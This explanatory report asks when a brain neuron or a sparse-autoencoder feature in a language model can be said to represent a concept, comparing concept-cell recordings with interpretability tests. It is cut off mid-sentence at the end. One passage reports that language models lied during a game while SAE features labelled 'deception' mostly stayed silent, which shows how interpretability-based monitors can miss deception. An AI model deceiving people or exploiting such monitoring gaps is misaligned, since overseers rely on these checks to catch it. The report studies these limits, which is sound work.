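# When a neuron or feature can be said to represent an abstract concept: tests across modality, wording, language and context

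## What is claimed when a unit is said to represent a concept

Brains and AI models both consist of many small parts, and researchers can measure the activity of some of them individually. When one part becomes active whenever a certain person, place or idea comes up, researchers often say it represents that concept. Neuroscientists use the name "concept cells" for neurons in the human memory system that respond to one familiar person or place. AI researchers describe features in language models for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and deception. In this report, a unit is any single thing whose activity researchers measure and interpret: a neuron in a brain, a neuron in an AI model, or a feature that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model.

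Neuronpedia, a public directory of features inside language models, gives the label "political leaders" to a feature at layer 53 of Google's language model Gemma-3-27B. Taken literally, the label implies that the feature activates on all text about political leaders, whatever the language, alphabet or wording, and only on such text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested the feature on a news sentence in which a leader named Hu gives advice to developing countries. The feature activated on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions, but not on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic.

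### What the activity of a unit is

Neurons send out spikes, brief electrical pulses that a nearby electrode can detect. Most neurons fire a little even when nothing relevant is happening, and this resting rate is called the baseline. A response is a rise above the baseline shortly after the person sees or hears something. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is central to memory. One neuron's firing rate rose from under 4 spikes per second to about 14 when the patient saw the actor Jackie Chan or read or heard his name.

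Whether a neuron "responded" depends on where researchers set the threshold. Rey and colleagues first required a spike count more than five standard deviations above the baseline average, along with two other conditions, and counted 134 responses. They then lowered the threshold to four standard deviations for other pictures and names of people the same neuron had already responded to, and the count rose to 159.

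A neuron in an AI model is a step in a calculation. The model multiplies a list of incoming numbers by learned weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result, a number rather than a series of spikes, is the neuron's activation for that input. Single neurons in language models are often hard to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) examined a random sample of 50 neurons in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

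This is the main reason why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands or millions. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of numbers at one layer of the model while it processes one word or word fragment. The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

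$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from those activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$. It penalises the difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and it also penalises total activation so that most features are zero on any given input. Each SAE feature has an activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ for each input and a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the model's activity space. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. In all their SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average word fragment. These features together accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to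 35% unexplained.

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. It reads the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a short description. Claude Sonnet wrote the label "political leaders" this way, and a second model, Gemini Flash Lite, wrote "political leaders or figures" for the same feature.

### Hits, misses and false positives

In *Selectivity and invariance for visual object perception*, Ison and Quian Quiroga (2008) distinguish two abilities using the example of a robot that must recognise Robert de Niro throughout a film. The robot needs invariance to recognise him from scene to scene, and selectivity to avoid confusing him with Al Pacino. For a single unit, selectivity means responding to one concept and not to others. Invariance concerns how the unit responds when the concept stays the same but its form changes. Form is the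 way the concept is presented, including whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a spoken name, and which language, alphabet or wording is used.

Both come down to counting. A hit is an input that contains the concept and on which the unit responds; a miss is an input that contains the concept and on which the unit stays silent. The miss rate is the share of concept-containing inputs that the unit misses, and the hit rate is one minus this. A false positive is a response to an input without the concept, and the false-positive rate is the share of such inputs on which the unit responds. Since a unit can do well in one form and badly in another, Karne computes the miss rate separately for each form $c$:

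$$\text{miss rate}(c) = \frac{\text{misses in form } c}{\text{inputs in form } c \text{ that contain the concept}}$$

The counts below are invented. They cover four units and 400 texts, 100 per column. Each cell gives the number of texts on which the unit fires.

| Unit | English, about political leaders | Serbian, about political leaders | English, about other things | Serbian, about other things |
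|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 95 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 94 | 94 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A is selective but not invariant. It almost never fires on other subjects, but its miss rate is 5% in English and 98% in Serbian. Unit B behaves the same in both languages, but its false-positive rate is 90%, so its firing carries no information about whether the text concerns politicians. Either pattern may still be useful to the system that contains it. Ison and Quian Quiroga mention a proposal that the visual system combines neurons that are selective but not invariant with neurons that are invariant but not selective, each covering a different aspect of what a person sees.

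Unit A is a problem for anyone who relies on labels. It fires on exactly 100 texts, 97 of them about political leaders. A language model that reads those texts will write "political leaders", and a person who checks the label against them will agree, because neither sees the 98 Serbian texts that the unit missed. Templeton and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own features. They measured what they call specificity, the degree to which the concept is present when the feature is active, by having another model rate about a thousand activating texts per feature on a scale from 0 to 3. They found it much harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when the concept is present, because that requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept.

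Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) partly solved the problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it for 10 new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores in a small Gemma model, 82, or about one in sixteen, failed to activate on at least half of the new texts, even without a change of language. Of these, 23 activated on a fifth or fewer. Bad test texts do not seem to explain the failures, because human judges rated 79% of a sample of the missed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for texts that had activated the feature. The true share of such features could be higher, since the method leaves out rare features and those that stop activating when their example texts are shortened.

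Unlike a neuron, an SAE feature can fail to fire on an example of its concept because the SAE has assigned that example to a different feature, even though the model may well represent the concept. This can happen because the feature is a learned approximation of the model's activity, not a working part of the model. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that does not fire on algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature fires instead.

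### Two senses of invariance

Units C and D in the table both respond more to political leaders than to other subjects in each language. They are therefore invariant in the weaker sense, called preserved selectivity, which requires a unit to respond more to its concept than to others in every form tested. Unit C qualifies even though it misses 40% of the Serbian texts, so calling a unit "invariant" tells the reader little without the miss rate for each form. The stronger sense is an indistinguishable response, where the unit's activity does not reveal which form was shown. On the table's counts, unit D meets this standard, but so does unit B, and so would a unit that never fires. An indistinguishable response is therefore only of interest in a unit that is also selective.

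Rey and colleagues draw this distinction for brain neurons. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, often keep their preference for an object when its size or position changes, but the strength of their response still varies with the view. To test whether response strength is more constant in medial temporal lobe neurons, the team showed each picture and name 30 times and compared pairs of stimuli for the same person, using only pairs in which the neuron responded to both. Response strength differed significantly in 20% of the pairs of pictures and in 35% of the pairs of a picture and a written name. The stronger sense therefore holds better between pictures than between pictures and names, though responses may differ slightly even in pairs without a significant difference.

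It is not obvious that a unit should meet the stronger standard. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different fields talk about representation, points out that an invariant signal is easier for the rest of a system to use because irrelevant detail has already been removed. But that detail is sometimes relevant. Rey and colleagues suggest that the difference between responses to names and to pictures may help a person remember whether they read about an event or saw it.

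The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of standard. Some changes alter an input's form but keep the concept, such as replacing a photograph with a drawing, translating an English sentence into Russian, rewording a paragraph, or putting the same person in a new story. The unit should still respond after any of these changes. A failure to respond counts as a miss only if the concept is still present. When Karne checked 60 apparent misses by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences.

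Other changes remove the concept but keep the surface, and the response should then disappear. Templeton and colleagues tried both kinds of change on a feature that fired when a Python program contained the misspelt variable name "rihgt". It also fired on the same misspelling in two other programming languages, and on errors that looked quite different, such as a division by zero. It did not fire when "rihgt" appeared in ordinary English directions for a walk. "Error in code" therefore fits everything they tried, while "misspelling" and "Python" do not. A photograph of a different actor in the same pose, or a story about honest people that is full of the word "lie", would also keep the surface and remove the concept. If a researcher changes only the form, a unit like B will pass every test, and the researcher will not discover that it responds to the surface.

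### Three strengths of claim

The sentence "this unit represents political leaders" can express at least three claims.

The weakest claim is that the unit correlates with the concept, meaning that its activity on the inputs tried depends statistically on whether the concept is present. Units A, C and D satisfy this. Such a correlation is a real finding, but it is easy to obtain, and Baker and colleagues note that in this sense a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

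A stronger claim is that the unit tracks the concept in every form. This requires that its miss rate is low in each form separately, and that it stops responding when the concept is removed but the surface features are kept. Only unit D meets both conditions, and only for English and Serbian text. "Every form" can only mean the forms that someone has tested, plus any others to which there is an argument for extending the result.

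The strongest claim is that the system uses the unit as that concept. Counting responses cannot establish this, even across many forms of the concept, because a unit might follow a concept perfectly while nothing else in the system depends on it. Testing the claim requires changing the unit's activity and observing the effect. When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error feature to a high value while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. Baker and colleagues cite neuroscience experiments in which researchers changed monkeys' judgements about which way a field of dots was moving by manipulating a motion-sensitive brain area.

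Saying that a unit represents something "as that concept" adds a further requirement. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property, meaning that it can be wrong about a particular input. The last criterion affects how to count false positives. Suppose a unit fires on faces and also on electrical sockets that look like faces. Baker and colleagues argue that if representing is only a matter of correlation, the unit represents "face or face-like socket" and has made no mistake. Firing on the socket is an error only if there is some independent reason to think the unit's function is to detect faces, such as what the rest of the system does when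 the unit fires. Labelling a unit "political leaders" assumes that its function has been established, though usually nobody has investigated it.

Baker and colleagues stress that a unit can represent a concept in the sense of actual use without meeting every condition of the weaker senses. For example, forcing unit A to a high value might make the model talk about presidents, even if unit A misses nearly every Serbian text about them. Successful steering is therefore no substitute for testing the forms. None of the three claims implies that the unit is the only one for its concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats that as part of a separate ideal, a one-to-one match between features and concepts.

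Correlation may be enough for exploring a model, but monitoring needs more. An alarm triggered by a "deception" feature depends on the claim that the feature tracks deception, because the alarm misses any deception during which the feature doesn't fire. Suppressing the feature to make the model honest depends on the claim that the model uses it. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a test in which language models lied during a game. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire in most of the deceptive transcripts, while a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The labels may still have accurately described the texts they were based on. Templeton and colleagues had warned about their own deception features that knowing about lies is different from lying. A feature that fires on stories of betrayal may be unrelated to what the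 model does when it deceives.

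## Recordings in the human brain: pictures, written names and spoken names

Recording a single neuron in a living person requires an electrode inside the brain. Researchers cannot ask that of healthy volunteers, so they work with epilepsy patients who already have electrodes for medical reasons. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. Drugs fail to control the seizures of about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures begin. When scans and scalp recordings do not locate that tissue, surgeons insert electrodes deep into the brain, and doctors monitor the patient for a few days to a couple of weeks until enough seizures have occurred. Researchers have no say over where the electrodes go, but surgeons often place them in the medial temporal lobe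 because some forms of epilepsy involve it. During the wait, patients can look at pictures, read names and say what they recognise.

Researchers record the neurons' spikes through microwires, each 40 thousandths of a millimetre wide, that stick out a few millimetres beyond the electrode's tip. One wire usually picks up several neurons, and software separates their spikes by shape. In a 16-minute recording that the 2014 review uses as an example, one wire picked up 17,439 spikes, which the software sorted into five groups. One group, with about 1% of the spikes, fired selectively to a picture of the Taj Mahal. This response could not be seen without the sorting. Neuroscientists call a group of spikes a single unit if it appears to come from one neuron, and a multi-unit if it mixes several neurons that the software could not separate. The difference matters for any claim about invariance, because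 when a multi-unit responds to both a face and a name, one neuron may be responding to the face and another to the name.

### The screening session and the testing session

Neurons in the medial temporal lobe that respond to pictures typically respond to only 1–3% of the pictures shown, so a researcher who chose one celebrity in advance would almost never find a neuron that responded. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues therefore searched in two stages, testing eight patients over 21 sessions.

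The first stage was a screening session, usually in the early morning. The patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, in a shuffled order. To keep the patient's attention, the team asked them to press a key after each picture to indicate whether it contained a human face. The researchers then quickly analysed the data to find the pictures that had triggered a response in at least one unit.

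The second stage, the testing session, followed as soon as possible because recording conditions can change within hours and the same neurons may be lost. For each person or object that had produced a response, the team showed three to eight pictures that varied as much as possible in clothing, size and viewpoint. An average testing session had about 89 pictures of 14 people or objects.

After screening alone, a researcher knows only that a neuron fires on one photograph of an actress. The neuron could be responding to her identity, her hair, her pose or the background, and only new photographs can show which. The evidence behind the usual labels for SAE features is closer to screening, because it comes only from inputs that already activate the feature.

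Researchers favour familiar pictures because, according to the 2014 review, neurons in this region respond most readily to pictures of relatives and the experimenters, then to pictures of celebrities, and least to pictures of strangers. The results therefore describe how the brain handles well-known people and places. Screening also relies mainly on pictures, so a neuron that responded to a name but to no picture would be hard to discover.

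### When a unit counts as responding

For each unit and picture, Quian Quiroga's team counted the spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared and took the median $s$ over the six presentations. They called this a response if

$$s > \mu_b + 5\sigma_b \quad \text{and} \quad s \ge 2,$$

where $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's baseline count, which they measured over an equally long period before the pictures appeared.

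The threshold of five standard deviations is demanding because the study made so many comparisons. The team recorded 993 units (343 single units and 650 multi-units) and showed about 89 pictures per session, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations of unit and picture. If baseline counts followed a bell curve, a threshold of two standard deviations would produce about 2,000 responses by chance. The two-spike requirement guards against false responses from very quiet neurons. The most famous unit in the study, in the left hippocampus of one patient, fired an average of 0.02 spikes in the baseline period. Five standard deviations above that is only 0.82 spikes, so a single stray spike would have exceeded the threshold.

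Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, each of these responded to 2.8% of the pictures in the session.

### The test against random sets of pictures

To decide whether a unit responded to a person or only to one photograph, Quian Quiroga and colleagues used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard way to describe how well a measurement separates two groups. In the case of the famous Jennifer Aniston unit, the patient saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed the actress alone. The team set a threshold above every picture's spike count, then lowered it gradually. At each step they counted every picture above the threshold as a response and recorded the hit rate for the seven Aniston pictures and the false-positive rate for the other 80. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate.

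For this unit, all seven Aniston pictures rose above the threshold before any other picture did. The curve therefore climbs to a hit rate of 1 while the false-positive rate is still 0, and the area under it is 1.00. A unit that ignored the difference between Aniston and everyone else would produce a curve along the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5. The area also has a direct interpretation. If $s_i$ is the response to the $i$-th of $n$ pictures of the person and $t_j$ the response to the $j$-th of $m$ other pictures, then

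$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\right).$$

This is the share of pairs in which the picture of the person drew more spikes than the other picture, with ties counting half. Here there were 7 × 80 = 560 pairs, and the Aniston picture drew more spikes in all of them.

An area above 0.5 could still arise by chance, especially because the team ran the test only on units that had already responded to something. They therefore drew 99 random sets of seven pictures from the session and computed the area for each set as though all seven showed one person. The unit passed only if its area for Aniston exceeded all 99. If the unit responded to the Aniston pictures no differently than to a random set, this would happen at most one time in a hundred.

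Suppose a unit fires on just one of the seven Aniston pictures and is silent for the rest of the session. About eight of the 99 random sets will include that picture and score as high as the Aniston set, so the unit fails the ROC test. Now suppose a unit fires equally strongly on four of the seven and on nothing else. Its area is 4/7 + ½ × 3/7, or about 0.79. A random set could match this only by including all four of those pictures, which will almost never happen, so the unit passes with a miss rate of 43%. Passing the test therefore shows that a unit's responses to the pictures of a person, taken as a group, rank above its responses to the other pictures. This is slightly weaker than preserved selectivity, which has to hold for every view.

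Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed: 38 for a person, six for a landmark, five for an animal and two for a food. Their areas ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94, so most were much closer to the Aniston unit's area than to that of the invented unit with four hits. Twenty-one of the 51 were multi-units. An analysis of single presentations gave 55 units and an analysis of variance gave 49, so the result does not depend much on the choice of statistic.

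The 51 units are 39% of the responsive units but only 5% of all units recorded. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, cites an estimate that 40% of the cells in the medial temporal lobe are tuned to such concepts. In the 2005 data, however, a figure near 40% is correct only for units that responded to at least one of the pictures.

### Who decides which pictures show the same concept

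Before computing a hit rate, researchers have to decide which pictures count as showing the concept. The Aniston unit did not respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. Quian Quiroga's team put those photographs among the 80 "other" pictures, so the lack of response counted as correct. Had they classified the photographs as pictures of Aniston, it would have counted as a series of misses and the area would have dropped below 1.00. Either classification can be defended, because a picture of a couple may bring to mind a different thought from a picture of one of them. But researchers need to base the decision on something other than the neuron's behaviour, such as the patient's account of what the picture shows, to avoid fitting the concept to the responses.

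In a different recording, a multi-unit responded to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified all the pictures of both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, which gave the researchers a basis for treating them as one landmark instead of counting the responses to the temple as false positives. With the pictures grouped this way, the area under the ROC curve was 0.97. The unit also responded to the written words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower". On this evidence, the activity followed what the patient took the building to be, which the researchers could discover only because they had asked. The case would be stronger with a single unit, because several neurons may have contributed to the multi-unit signal.

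A hippocampal unit in another patient passed a more direct test of whether it responded to identity rather than appearance. It responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had played on film. It did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. Scientific American adds that the neuron fired to Berry in the Catwoman mask if the patient knew it was her.

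### Written and spoken names

Even very different photographs of a face share some visual features, but a written name shares none with the face, so only someone who has learned the connection can link the two. The Halle Berry unit also responded to her written name, with an area of 0.99 over the whole set. Of the 132 responsive units in the 2005 study, it was one of only eight that responded selectively to a person or object and to its written name, but to no other name. The true number may be a little higher, because the team showed names in only 18 of the 21 testing sessions.

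Four years later, Quian Quiroga and three co-authors added sound. In *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), they presented each person or object through three pictures, the written name, and the name spoken by a computer voice. National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam* reports a sample of more than 750 neurons in seven patients. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, responded to all three pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to no other picture, text or sound. Another entorhinal neuron responded to the name of the *Star Wars* character Luke Skywalker in both a male and a female voice,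 so its response did not depend on the sound of one recording.

In the 2009 study, five neurons responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had met only after arriving at the hospital. The connections behind these responses must have formed within a day or two, and the responses cannot reflect a feature that the visual system extracts from all faces of a certain type. Responses across pictures, text and sound also became more common at higher stages of the medial temporal lobe, where information from different senses comes together.

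Some neurons respond to smells as well as pictures and written words. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the written word and the smell. A second neuron, in a brain area that processes smells, responded to liquorice in all three forms and also to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets. These two examples don't show how common such neurons are.

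### Thirty presentations of each stimulus

Six presentations are enough to show that a neuron responded to a photograph and to a name, but hardly enough to tell whether the two responses were the same. In 2020, Rey and colleagues raised the number to 30. They recorded 450 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of six patients in Buenos Aires, again using three pictures, a written name and a spoken name for each person. Thirty-five units responded. Some responded to more than one person, so the team counted each pairing of a unit with a person it responded to, for a total of 47.

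In 36 of the 47 combinations (77%), the unit fired significantly more to the three pictures of the person than to three pictures of other people. A unit that responded to one picture of someone had a 78% chance of responding to another. The screening picture might have inflated that figure, since the team had selected it because the unit responded to it, but the chance was still 75% when only new pictures were counted. Units responded less often to names, with responses to the written name in 38% of combinations and to the spoken name in 45%. The unit showed invariance across the pictures and responded to both the written and spoken names in only 13 combinations (28%).

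Rey's team compared the strength and latency of responses to pairs of stimuli for the same person. Latency is the time between the start of the stimulus and the start of the response. Each table entry gives the share of pairs with a significant difference.

| Pair of stimuli for the same person | Strength, both elicited a response | Latency, both elicited a response | Strength, all pairs | Latency, all pairs |
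|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% | 25% | 10% |
| Picture and written name | 35% | 44% | 57% | 50% |
| Picture and spoken name | 37% | 55% | 50% | 49% |

The first of the two columns for strength leaves out every name to which the unit failed to respond, even though such failures are the clearest way a response can differ between forms. The later column includes them by pairing each picture that elicited a response with its name, whether or not the unit responded to the name. In that column, response strength alone distinguished the picture from the written name in more than half of the comparisons.

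When a neuron responds to both a picture and a name, timing distinguishes the two responses even more clearly than strength does. Responses to names start later, perhaps because reading or hearing a word takes longer than recognising a face. The numbers of spikes may therefore be similar while their timing still carries information about the form of the stimulus. Whether this violates the stronger sense of invariance, which requires indistinguishable responses, depends on whether the rest of the brain uses the delay.

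Responses to pictures came closer to meeting the stronger standard. Rey's team trained a decoder, a statistical program that predicts the stimulus from the spike count on a single presentation, to distinguish among the pictures that had activated each unit. It beat chance for only seven of the 35 units. For one hippocampal neuron that responded to three pictures of the Argentine celebrity Charlotte Caniggia, the decoder was right 30% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 33 of the 35 units, other decoders could distinguish a person who activated the unit from one who did not. For most of these units, then, the spike count indicated whether the patient was looking at a picture of that person, but not which picture.

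### How the count falls as forms are added

The largest and newest of these data sets comes from Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients in Bonn. After a morning screening of 100–150 pictures, they chose up to 12 that had elicited responses. In the evening they showed those pictures, together with the written names, 20 times each. They repeated this later that evening and once more the next morning.

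They measured selectivity by comparing each stimulus with the others in the session, where the 2005 study had compared it with the baseline. If $N_i$ is the average number of spikes for stimulus $i$, its selectivity index is

$$\text{SI}_i = \frac{N_i - \text{mean}_{j \ne i}(N_j)}{\text{std}_{j \ne i}(N_j)}.$$

An index of 5 or more was practically enough to count as a response. Below that, down to 1, the lower the index, the stronger the statistical evidence had to be that firing had risen above the baseline. Of the 339 units that responded to at least one picture, the team removed 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 selective units. Of these, 86 also responded to the matching written name, and the paper uses the term "concept cell" only for them.

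The table compares the three studies. The figures for 2005 and 2026 are numbers of units, and those for 2020 are numbers of pairs of one unit and one person.

| | Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 2005 | Rey and colleagues, 2020 | Niediek and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units recorded | 993 | 450 | 1,415 |
| Responsive | 132 | 47 (in 35 units) | 339, of which 314 to one picture only |
| Invariant across several pictures | 51 | 36 | not tested |
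| Respond to the written name | 8 | 18 | 86 |
| Respond to the spoken name | not tested | 21 | not tested |
| Pass with pictures and both kinds of name | not tested | 13 | not tested |

In every study, most units that responded to a picture did not also respond to the name. The share that responded to the written name varied widely. It was 6% of responsive units in the 2005 study, 38% of combinations in the 2020 study and 27% of selective units in the 2026 study.

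Differences in method probably explain much of this variation. Six presentations are less likely to reveal a weak response than 20 or 30. The 2005 team counted spikes only up to one second after the stimulus appeared, which may have cut off some of the slower responses to names. Rey's team started the counting window when the response began. They also applied a lower threshold once a unit had responded to a person, which may have allowed more names to count as eliciting a response. Niediek's team accepted a name with a selectivity index of 3 without further statistical evidence, a more lenient rule than the one for pictures.

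Responses to written names also vary by brain area. In the 2026 data, 40 of 93 selective units in the amygdala and 31 of 98 in the hippocampus responded to the written name, but only 15 of 123 did in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area that sends information to the hippocampus. Excluding the parahippocampal units raises the overall share from 27% to 37%, almost exactly what Rey's team found in the hippocampus and amygdala. In the 2005 study, parahippocampal units had the highest pass rate on the ROC test across pictures (11 of 20), but none of the eight units that responded to names was parahippocampal. Rey's team found responses to names more often in the hippocampus than in the amygdala, while Niediek's team found the reverse.

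The meaning of "concept cell" also varies somewhat between studies. Niediek and colleagues introduce the term for neurons that respond to different pictures of a person or object and even to its written and spoken name, but their own criterion requires a response to only one picture and the written name. This is stricter than the 2005 criterion because it includes a name, but it does not require responses to other pictures or the spoken name. Some of the 86 units might therefore not respond to a second photograph of the same person. The Buenos Aires figures suggest that this would be uncommon, but the Bonn team did not test it.

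### Recall with no picture of the concept on the screen

The Bonn patients also recalled concepts from memory. The team built a short story from each patient's chosen pictures, with one picture and a few linking sentences on each of 6 to 12 slides. Patients learned the story in the evening and then had to name its concepts in order, six times. The picture of each concept appeared only after the patient had tried to name it. The researchers compared firing in the five seconds before a neuron's preferred picture appeared with firing in the corresponding seconds before the other pictures.

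Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more when the patient was recalling the cell's preferred concept. The average rise was about 1.5 standard deviations in the hippocampus and 0.75 in the amygdala, using the standard deviation of the neuron's firing during recall of the other concepts. Parahippocampal units showed no significant rise. A shared visual feature cannot explain these responses, since the only picture on the screen was of the previous concept in the story.

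Recall still involved some sensory input. The picture appeared as soon as the patient had said the name, so the five seconds include the patient's own voice, and a neuron that responds to the spoken name could fire for that reason alone. However, the paper shows examples in which firing began before the patient spoke, in one case several seconds before the picture appeared. The averages do not separate firing before speech from firing during it.

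In the recall data, a response to the written name was a fairly good sign that a neuron would also fire when the patient merely thought of the person, especially in the hippocampus. All 98 selective hippocampal units, including the concept cells, averaged a rise of 0.66 during recall. If the averages cover all the units counted earlier, the 67 that had not responded to the written name averaged only about 0.26. In the amygdala, the same calculation gives about 0.36 for the units without a name response, roughly half the figure for concept cells. The name test probably still excludes some neurons that are not tied to the picture.

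## Recordings in the human brain: the same person in different stories and tasks

A neuron that responds to every photograph of Jackie Chan and to his name might still do so only in certain situations. In rodents and monkeys, neurons in the hippocampus commonly change their responses when the animal's environment or task changes, which would help the brain keep similar memories separate. If human concept cells behave the same way, a neuron that seems to represent Jackie Chan in general represents him only in a particular situation.

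### Two stories about each person

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients, over 21 sessions in London and Buenos Aires. For each session they chose two people or places from the screening. Where possible, they chose two that had activated different neurons, so that each could serve as the control for the other's neuron. They then wrote two short stories about each. Every story used four pictures, each with a sentence, to present a time, a place, a person and an event. In one, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, spots Jackie Chan and gets a compliment on a colourful shirt. In five sessions the chosen items were places, so the two stories about each item shared a place but featured different people.

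Patients followed all four stories, then saw the opening picture of each and had 12 seconds to retell the rest. They repeated this cycle 10 to 15 times. For the learning phase, the team counted spikes for half a second from the start of the response and ran a two-way analysis of variance, which separates the effect of the person or place from the effect of the story. Thirty-three units responded differently to the two people or places, and only one of these also responded differently to the two stories. A more typical neuron, in the left hippocampus, increased its firing from about 5 to 25 spikes per second for the Argentine television host Diego Topa in both stories and did not respond to Jackie Chan.

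The same photograph appeared in both stories, so a neuron that responded only to that photograph would also have passed the test. Recall is a better test because patients retold the stories without seeing the person's picture. Rey and colleagues could analyse 22 of the 33 units during recall, and none distinguished between the stories. However, six of the 22 did not clearly distinguish between the two people either, so the useful evidence comes from the other 16.

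Some neurons might respond only to a combination of person and story, such as Jackie Chan at Christmas, so the team also checked the 704 units that had not distinguished between the people. None of them distinguished between the stories during learning. This is surprising, because a 1% threshold should produce about seven false positives by chance. The full criterion may have been stricter than the threshold suggests, and so could have missed weak effects.

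A decoder avoids this problem because it uses every recorded neuron, not just those that meet a criterion. With an average of 35 neurons per session, it identified the person or place in 84% of learning trials but the story in only 46%, where chance was 50% for each. It chose correctly among all four stories 39% of the time. Identifying the person 84% of the time and guessing the story would give 42%, so there is no sign that the decoder had any information about the story. The recall results were similar, at 75% for the person and 45% for the story.

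### From "no significant difference" to equivalence

Most of these results are failures to find a difference, which do not by themselves show that the responses are the same. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the neuron's average response is equal in both stories. A high p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. This is likely when there are few presentations or when the neuron's firing varies a lot between presentations. If researchers treat "not significant" as "invariant", they will classify more neurons as invariant when they use fewer presentations or have noisier recordings.

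Rey and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, the two one-sided tests procedure, which pharmacologists use to check whether, for example, a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. The procedure then tests two hypotheses: that the true difference is $-\Delta$ or lower, and that it is $\Delta$ or higher. If the data reject both, the researcher can conclude that the true difference lies inside the margin. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the average spike counts in the two stories, $s_1$ and $s_2$ their standard deviations, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of presentations. The test statistics are

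$$t_L = \frac{m_1 - m_2 + \Delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{m_1 - m_2 - \Delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}.$$

The responses count as equivalent if $t_L$ is above a critical value and $t_U$ is below the negative of that value. The table applies this test to two invented neurons, with a margin of four spikes and an error rate of 5%.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
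|---|---|---|
| Presentations per story | 5 | 15 |
| Average spikes in the two stories | 12 and 9 | 12 and 11 |
| Standard deviation in each story | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary test for a difference | t = 1.19, not significant | t = 0.68, not significant |
| $t_L$ | 2.77 | 3.42 |
| $t_U$ | −0.40 | −2.05 |
| Critical value | 1.86 | 1.70 |
| Conclusion | inconclusive | equivalent |

Neither neuron's response differs significantly between the two stories, but only neuron 2's responses are statistically equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for neuron 1 runs from about three more spikes in the second story to about nine more in the first, so that neuron might respond much more weakly in one story than in the other.

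In the real data, at least 95% of the comparisons without a significant difference passed the equivalence test. How much this proves depends on the margin, which Rey and colleagues set in units of the neuron's own standard deviation:

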